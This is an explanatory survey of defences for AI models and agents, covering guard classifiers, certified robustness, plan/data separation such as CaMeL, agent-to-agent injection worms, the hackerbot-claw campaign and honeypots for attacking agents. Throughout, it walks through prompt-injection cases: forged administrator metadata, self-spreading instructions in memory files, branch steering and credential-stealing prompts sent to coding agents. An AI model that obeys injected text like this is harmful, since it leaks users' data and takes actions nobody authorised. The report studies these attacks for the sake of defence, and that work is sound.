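Two guards trained on the same examples will probably share some errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the best weights on the same attacks they tested on, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination.

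Likewise, a guard that recognises only the jailbreaks its target already refuses is of little use, however accurate it seems when tested alone.

Two screens can also double the number of false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and either can block a request on its own, together they may block up to 0.2%. The developer can keep the total false-alarm rate fixed by combining their scores and setting one threshold, as Anthropic does.

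These figures are for attacks that don't change. An attacker who keeps trying independent attacks gets past one screen after 20 attempts on average, and past two independent screens after 400. But if the attacker can tell which screen blocked a message, and the part of the message that gets it past one screen doesn't affect the other, the attacker can beat them one at a time, in about 40 attempts.

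Anthropic's earlier guard used one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies. Attackers got past the first by scattering the request through the prompt, and past the second by having the model reply in code words. A single classifier that reads both can judge a disguised reply alongside the prompt that set up the disguise.

Attacking both models is easier with their weights. A purifier followed by a classifier forms one longer network, so an attacker can search for an input that defeats the combination. With a separate guard, the attacker can add the guard's loss to the target's and search for an input that lowers both. Athalye and colleagues note that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest member. The people who attacked Anthropic's guards had no gradients, so their low success rates don't show that guards are sturdier than purifiers. Given the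 weights of an OpenAI guard model, the agent-written searches in *Claudini* got many more harmful queries past it than earlier search methods did.

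## Limiting the damage whatever the attacker finds

Adversarial training and guard models tend to work best on attacks like those in their training data. A developer can also set a limit that holds for attacks nobody has invented yet. For a classifier, the limit is a certificate, which proves that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the answer. For an agent, the developer restricts what the model can do if it is deceived.

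### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give any image classifier a certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Earlier papers had proved looser guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest one possible. If the classifier gives the same label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, no change shorter than

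R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, which runs from 0 to 1. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and at least 99% of the copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.0030, about three quarters of one of the 255 brightness levels. Lee and Kim's ImageNet test of purifiers allowed changes of up to four levels at every value, which makes the total change more than five times as long.

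The proof asks how much harm a shift of the image could do to the vote. When the attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. Of all the classifiers that get 99% of the original cloud right, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with all of its errors on the side the attacker is moving towards. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the shift brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer. The original label therefore keeps at least

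Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the copies, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. The cat in the first worked example had a score of 0.5, and the shortest change that flips its label has a length of 0.90. Smoothing certifies the same length. The attack that moved every value by 8/255 had a length of 1.74, well beyond what the certificate covers.

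The theorem holds for any classifier, so a developer can put a purifier in front of it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) adds noise to the input, removes it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure uses the same parts, but its measured robustness fell once researchers computed better gradients. Better gradients can't invalidate the smoothing guarantee, because it is proved by counting the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input.

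### What certificates cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The method had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large, and it took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they show only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ.

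Labelling an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause the system to decline by altering an image to bring the vote closer to a tie, even with a change smaller than the certified radius.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. In 2019, the smoothed network with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly and had a certificate for 49%. The best network at a radius of 3.0 classified 44% correctly and had a certificate for 12%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, the best among the methods it compared. Smoothing with diffusion models still gives the strongest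 ImageNet certificates, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The method in that paper gives weaker certificates but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

Other certificates need no random sampling. One approach replaces each pixel value with a range, such as 92 to 108, and works out the range of every later value in the network. If the true label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so developers have to train the network to keep them narrow.

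*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks on CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracy was 65% for changes of up to 2/255 per value and 40% for changes of up to 8/255. The network that reached 40% classified only 55% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained networks score about 94% on unaltered images and 74% under attack, but there is no proof that a stronger attack won't lower the 74%.

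Another approach limits how much the network's scores can change when the input changes. If moving the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most r, and the top score leads the next by m, then no change shorter than m/√2 can alter the label. Such networks used to be small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

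Certificates can also cover attacks that use a visible sticker. *CertMask* (2025) certifies images against any square patch that takes up at most 3% of the picture, whatever the attacker draws on the patch.

### Certificates for language models

An attack on a language model changes words, so a certificate needs a different measure of size. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's replies. If each copy independently defeats the jailbreak with probability α, the chance that at least half of them do is

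Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N

as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out. With ten copies, this is 99.4% if α is 0.8 but only 37% if α is 0.4. The vote therefore helps only when random typos usually spoil the attack.

The calculation of α assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on GCG suffixes and on PAIR's ordinary prose and found that success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption based on such measurements. The resulting guarantee is more believable, but it depends on how known attacks behave, and a certificate should avoid that dependence.

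*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts changed tokens instead. It classifies many random samples of a prompt's tokens and takes a vote. If an attacker changes three tokens out of 100, a sample of 20 tokens misses all three changes 51% of the time, while a sample of 80 misses them 0.7% of the time. Smaller samples give a stronger guarantee but leave less text to classify. The proof doesn't depend on how the attack works, but it covers only a few changes to an existing prompt, and someone writing a jailbreak can write the whole prompt.

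Certification also takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a certificate needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. If a model takes one second to reply, 100,000 samples take about 28 hours on one machine. The paper studies how much weaker the certificate becomes with fewer samples.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

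Certificates of this kind don't cover an agent that reads a stranger's email, because the stranger can write anything. But the developer can control what happens after the model reads the email.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that better detection of malicious text didn't solve it. A language model reads commands and data as one stream of text, so the software around it has to keep the two separate.

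In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, and a reader handles untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which the planner writes its plan as a short program. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

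*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which planned branch the program takes but can't add a new one.

### One malicious email

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a printing company and send the total to their accountant. An attacker has written the email that contains the invoice and added an instruction to it to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address.

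1. Before anyone opens the email, the planner writes a program: fetch the company's latest message, extract the total as a number, and send that number to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
2. The interpreter fetches the message and labels it as untrusted.
3. The reader model extracts the total. Assume the injection deceives it completely. It has no tool that forwards mail, so it can only return a value, and the program rejects anything but a number.
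4. The interpreter checks the rules for sending email. The address came from the user's contacts and the rules allow the accountant to see invoice totals, so it sends the number.

An ordinary agent would have read the same instruction while it had access to the mail tools.

The fixed plan does not stop every attack. If the user asks the agent to send a bank statement to the address given in the email, the plan already includes sending the statement, and the attacker only has to supply the address. The rules have to stop this, using the interpreter's record that the statement is private and that the address came from an untrusted email. The interpreter can then block the call or ask the user.

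The agent can also carry out every step correctly with a false number. If the email gives the total as $9,400 instead of $940, the accountant gets the wrong figure, and no rule about where data may flow can detect the error.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL's own paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

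Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) got a less favourable result in *The LLMbda Calculus* when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own competing agent, Randori. They ran every task three times without attacks and also tested nine injections against each.

| Agent | Underlying model | Tasks completed without an attack | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
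| CaMeL without rules | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with rules | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without rules means little. The drop in CaMeL's completion rate with its rules on is harder to attribute to chance. A third system, TypeGuard, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 completed to eight.

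The injections rarely succeeded even without rules. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and injection, the plan would never include the action the attacker wanted. The rules matter in the other 47. The attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who could guess the plan would concentrate on tasks where it included an action they could use.

A planner can undo its own protection through the program it writes. In one failure, the task was to follow the instructions in a file precisely, so the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

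Randori recovers some of the lost tasks by letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. It also tests each program in a simulated bank before running it on the real one. Removing the advance approvals lowered MiMo-v2.5's completion rate from 65% to 54%. But both successful attacks on Randori relied on such an approval. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

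### Plans for screens and for several agents

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that uses a screen because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

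It also allowed an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so the agent follows its planned branch for closing the notice and lands on the attacker's website. Rules do little to prevent this because an instruction such as "click at this point" doesn't specify what the click will do.

Fixed plans can also fail without an attacker. *Kaer* (2026) coordinates several agents and writes a new plan only when one of them reports a failure. In some tasks, the first plan left out a necessary source of information, but every agent reported success, so the system never corrected the plan. Kaer completed fewer tasks than any of the four other systems tested with one underlying model, but with another it was the most secure of the five and about as useful as the best version of ControlValve, a rival system. ControlValve lost usefulness mostly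 because it enforced its rules, as CaMeL did.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, covered 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently cost time and tokens.

### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions

Someone has to decide which data may go where, and rules written for one set of tools may not fit another. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because its rules were specific to a benchmark. It also left out a defence called ROPE, which would have needed new safety settings for all 349 environments in the test.

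A language model can write the rules instead, as in Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Attackers can then target the rule-writing model too. In a small test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, the attack on that model failed. But Progent lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

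The simplest rule is to withhold tools the agent doesn't need. An agent that only summarises mail can have read access but no ability to send or delete anything. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends combining checks on tool calls with isolation and separate privileges for different parts of the system. Chu warns that a series of permitted actions can still do damage that none of them would do alone. A payment limit should therefore apply to the day's total as well as to each transfer.

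The agent can ask the user about actions the rules don't settle. This allows more tasks, but people who get too many requests stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that asks only when a tool call fails a check on where its data came from, and that plans tasks to avoid such calls. Tests often simulate the user, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) does in one setting, so they don't show whether a tired person would notice a bad request. The request should show the actual recipient, amount or file, because a deceived agent could write a misleading summary.

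### Leaks in the interpreter

The interpreter has to track data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and then changes it to "false" if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes the change. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can send an email that reveals that the balance is high.

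CaMeL can also leak secrets through retries. Whether its rules block a program can depend on a secret, and the retry loop runs outside the tracked part of the system, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about the secret. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. An attacker can't use injected text to directly order the planner to write a program that leaks a secret this way, but the planner receives censored error messages from failed attempts.

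Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language and a computer-checked proof that secret values in its programs can't affect public outputs. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes the developer has labelled data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

### What each approach proves

| | Randomised smoothing | Separating the plan from untrusted text |
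|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No change shorter than R alters the majority label | Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan or send data where the rules forbid |
| Holds even if | The attacker knows the weights and the defence | The injection completely deceives the reader model |
| Assumes | A limit on the length of the change, and enough random samples | A trustworthy request, correct labels and rules, and an interpreter without leaks |
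| Doesn't cover | Larger changes, or an image the classifier already gets wrong | False content, misleading summaries, and harmful actions the rules permit |
| Main cost | Thousands of runs per certificate, and lower accuracy | More tokens, fewer completed tasks, and the work of writing rules |

Smoothing certifies each image separately. The network that certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 gave no such guarantee for the other 51%, but a failure on one image doesn't weaken the certificate on another. An agent's restrictions, however, apply to every task, so one wrong label or missing rule can expose every task that depends on it. A tester should therefore attack the assumptions behind those restrictions directly, for instance by getting a user to paste a stranger's text into a request so that the system treats the text as trusted.

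## Defending deployed agents against attacking agents

In a test that Wallace and colleagues reported in July 2026, GPT-Red attacked a vending-machine agent at OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: a price cut, a nearly free new item and the cancellation of another customer's order.

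GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely matched the real system, so it could send a message, see which tools the simulated agent called, and try again. Its attack on the real agent contained fake metadata that labelled the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

### Checks for each step

OpenAI says it is testing new safeguards but doesn't describe them. The table shows what three common checks would have done if code outside the model had enforced them.

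| Attacker's goal | Identity check | Price rule | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a price to $0.50 | Stops it if only administrators can change prices | A minimum tied to the item's cost stops it | Stops it if the approver sees the old and new prices |
| Order a $100 item and offer it for $0.50 | Stops the price change, but perhaps not the order, since customers can ask for new products | A minimum tied to cost stops the price but not the order | A spending limit holds the order until someone approves it |
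| Cancel another customer's order | Stops it if only the buyer or an administrator can cancel | No effect | Stops it if the buyer has to confirm |

The identity check helps most here, but it has to use Slack's record of which account sent each message, which nothing typed in the message can change. Program code can compare that account with a list of administrators before it runs a tool. The check then doesn't depend on the model's output about who is an administrator, which is what GPT-Red manipulated.

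Price rules still help if an attacker steals an administrator's account. The vending machine had a minimum price, but it was $0.50, so the attack stayed within the rule. A limit on how fast prices can fall would have been harder to get around. If the agent can cut a price by at most 20% a day, lowering it from $100 to $0.50 takes 24 days, which gives someone time to notice.

The simulation also gave GPT-Red an advantage over most outsiders, who would have to build their own copy of the system or practise on the real machine, where every failed attempt leaves a message in Slack.

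### How an attack spreads between agents

Agents often read what other agents write, so an injection can spread by making one agent copy it into a message, a shared memory or a document that another agent will read.

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate ‘new kind of cyberattack’* (2024) explains that they named it after a worm that reached about 6,000 computers in 1988. Their targets were email assistants that store incoming mail in a database and look up relevant messages when writing a reply. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, describes an attack that works roughly like this:

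1. The attacker sends an email containing the injection, and the assistant stores it.
2. When the assistant later answers someone else, the database search brings up the stored email.
3. The injection makes the language model put private data and a copy of the injection into the reply.
4. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle starts again.

The attack doesn't require anyone to click on anything. It worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, but Nassi and colleagues didn't test it on a publicly available assistant.

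In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which Pengfei He and colleagues published in 2025, a language model intercepts the messages addressed to one agent in a team and rewrites them to steer what that agent does next. The attacker doesn't need to take over any agent. Testing each agent separately would miss this, because the weakness is in the channel between them. Signing each message lets the receiver detect changes made in transit, but it doesn't help if the sender is already infected.

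Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested longer chains of agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox but kept two files between sessions, and the software added their contents to the agent's system prompt. One of the files, SOUL.md, accounted for 88% of the attempts to pass on an injection, and these attempts infected the next agent 55% of the time.

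In a simple model, each infected agent passes the text to m others, and each of those becomes infected with probability q, so one infection causes mq new ones on average. The outbreak tends to die out when mq is below 1. If q is 55%, an infected agent with one contact causes an average of 0.55 new infections, and one with two contacts causes 1.1. Restricting who can write to an agent's permanent instructions could therefore stop an outbreak even if some injections still work.

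Success rates varied widely around the 55% average, however. In another test, the researchers passed injections through 20 agents in a row, deleting every file except SOUL.md at each step. All four injections that contained instructions for a specific harmful action survived to the end, and some changed along the way and became more infectious. At 55% per step, an injection would survive 20 steps about six times in a million, so the success rate per step in this test must have been much higher.

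More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 ignored an injection in a simulated coding team but was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the injection in its SOUL.md file, deleted it and warned the agent it was dealing with. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the most easily infected, while those with a queue of coding tasks spread injections less.

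The best defence was a one-paragraph warning in the system prompt. The researchers spent 15 rounds revising their injections to get past it on Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in the chain. The test was adaptive, but it covered only one model and a modest number of attempts, and Nasr and colleagues broke other prompting-based defences with longer searches. The warning is still worth using because it adds so little text to the prompt.

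An attacker can also use one agent's authority to command another. According to РБК-Україна's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, researchers at Pillar Security found that an injection could make a public bot in one of Google's code repositories write a command to a more powerful bot. The repository treated the public bot as a trusted collaborator, so the more powerful bot carried out the command. Google fixed the flaw but declined to pay a bounty, arguing that an attacker would still need some social engineering and a person's final approval. The more powerful bot should have checked who started the request as well as which account delivered it.

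### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented case of an AI attacker targeting other AI agents is a campaign from February and March 2026, in which a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked public software projects. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) and two later investigations document its actions in detail.

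One project used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with orders to edit a document, commit the edit and post a false approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like ordinary project policy, and Claude refused those too. Sharma notes that Claude's permitted tools did not include writing files, so the orders to change files would probably have failed even if Claude had tried to follow them.

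The other AI target was a Claude agent that sorts bug reports for the software company Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker used two injections to try to make it label every open issue and edit a file that lists code owners. The agent ignored both injections. The attacker's text mentioned some of the defensive instructions in the agent's prompt, so keeping those instructions secret would have been a poor defence.

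These four failed injections are still compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. All four also used fairly crude text against Claude models, so they are weak evidence about how better attackers would do.

The same attacker did much better against ordinary software. It hid commands in file names, branch names and scripts, and automated workflows ran them. Sharma says in one place that this worked against at least four of seven projects, and in another that it worked against at least six. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, considers one of these successes, against a Microsoft project, unconfirmed. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker stole a credential and took over the repository.

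In another attack on AI agents, the attacker used the stolen access to publish a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. It tried to start five different coding agents on a developer's machine with their permission checks off, using a prompt of about 2,000 words with instructions to collect passwords and keys for a supposed legal investigation. A later version would have created public repositories to hold the stolen data, but Cohen found none, so that version may have had no victims. The earlier version could have sent data by other routes.

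It is less clear how much of the campaign was autonomous. Cohen's summary calls autonomous operation highly likely, but the detailed assessment concludes that a person directed a language model. The account submitted a change 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests automation. But someone started ten of its workflow runs by hand, and the activity fell into two regular daily periods. It is therefore safer to describe the attacker as AI-assisted than as autonomous.

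Other reports describe attacks on agents but don't show that the attacker was an AI. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) cites Google's finding that malicious injections on public web pages rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer, but nobody knows who wrote it or how it got there.

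Training a model to resist injections does nothing to stop AI from breaking into ordinary computer systems, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent framework that performed thousands of actions, and OpenAI later said its own agent was responsible, according to Scientific American. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes another example, an experimental worm that spread to an average of 20.4 of 33 test machines by exploiting known software flaws.

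### Decoys for attacking agents

An attacking agent is itself vulnerable because it has to read what its target sends back. A defender can plant decoys, such as fake pages and passwords, that legitimate users have no reason to use, so anyone who uses one is probably an attacker.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) built a defence of this kind for web applications. Before any attack, language models read the application's code, predict where an attacker will probe, and plan the decoys. A fixed program then monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a decoy or sends attack code to one of the predicted places, the program redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets.

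Researchers tested this defense against Claude Opus 4.8 and against the attack framework ARTEX, which ran on a DeepSeek model. Criminals and spies had used ARTEX in real intrusions within weeks of its release.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system broken, no defence | Real system broken, with decoys | Only the copy broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
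| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy, as the last column shows. The zeros are less certain than they look because nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with decoys. On the 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence and had a valid run with it, the true rate could be as high as 11.6%.

The program typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. Planning the decoys cost about $2 per application. The predictions included the actual flaw in only 22 of 39 plans, so the defence often relied on the attacker trying something else first, and an attacker that went straight to an unpredicted flaw might get through.

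Some attackers mistook decoys for real secrets more often than others. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it also called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, but the program still diverted it in most of them, because the program responds to a visitor's actions regardless of whether the visitor recognizes the decoys.

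It is unknown whether the defence would survive an adaptive attacker. Roh and colleagues told both attackers to be wary of convenient shortcuts but gave them no method for detecting decoys. An attacker could change its network address after each probe to appear to be a new visitor, or it could search for differences between the copy and the real system. Roh and colleagues also cite research in which prompting made agents good at spotting such decoys, which security engineers call honeypots.

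The experiments didn't compare diverting suspected attackers to a fake application with blocking them. Diversion lets the defender watch the attack continue, but a customer mistaken for an attacker ends up using the fake application. In 117 runs, a program that followed ordinary links was never diverted, but it didn't log in, search or upload files as real customers do.

Systems that leave the real target reachable depend more on the attacker being fooled by a decoy. Roh and colleagues report that one of them, AgentTrap, reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another, AgentSnare, lured attackers into a fake server, and none broke into the real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks.

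False feedback works against attackers that stop at the first apparent success. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of real success and the defender makes another 18% look successful. The first apparent success is then real only one time in ten (2/20). False feedback stops working if the attacker can check its results. In one run, ARTEX tried a planted password and, when the login failed, identified the password as a decoy.

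A defender can also use prompt injection against an attacker. Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced in 2024, plants instructions in a server's responses for an attacking model to waste its time or run a command that exposes the attacker's own machine. Better training against injection weakens this defense because it also protects attackers' models. Striking back is also risky because the attacking program may be running on an innocent person's hijacked computer, as the experimental worm did.

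### After an attack

Defenders should respond to an attack in a fixed order: detect it, contain it, preserve the records, add the attack to the tests, retrain, and retest. Detection alone isn't enough, as Datadog's timeline shows. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to review proposed changes, raised an alarm 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw's first submission. The workflow had tried to run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alarm, and the attempt failed only because the command was faulty. A second submission 18 minutes later succeeded. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first alarm.

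The damage was small because Datadog had restricted the workflow. The attacker could add a harmless branch but couldn't change the main code, and Hamsen and colleagues found no critical secrets at risk. They had first asked which secrets the workflow could reach, what its credentials allowed, and whether an attacker could replace the published code.

Defenders have to contain a compromised agent quickly. In the Trivy attack, the attacker used the stolen credential 19 minutes after the workflow ran. The defender should disable the agent's tools, cancel its credentials and cut its connections to other agents. If the agent has a memory, the defender should also restore its permanent files from a copy made before the attack. Clearing its working files isn't enough, since injections survived in SOUL.md after researchers deleted everything else.

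Before restoring anything, the defender should save what the agent read, its memory and system prompt, the exact model version, and every tool call. Trivy's workflow history disappeared from public view after the attack, and Sharma had to work partly from a cached search result. The project that used Claude as a reviewer had hidden the model's full output, but a separate job summary preserved its reasoning and tool calls, so outsiders could confirm that Claude had refused.

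Defenders then use the saved attack as a test case, along with variations on its wording, goal and entry point. They should keep some of these out of training to test whether a fix works beyond the original example.

Most companies that run agents can't retrain the underlying model, but they can report attacks to its developer, switch models or tighten permissions. Switching models can make a large difference. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful prompt injection against Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5.

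The retest should begin with the original attack, repeated many times because agents don't behave identically on every run. Even after a hundred failures in a row, the attack's true success rate could still be about 3%. The attacker should then be allowed to adapt to the repaired system. For the vending machine, that would mean letting GPT-Red practise on a simulation that includes the new safeguards before it attacks the real machine again. OpenAI's July report gives no results from such a test.
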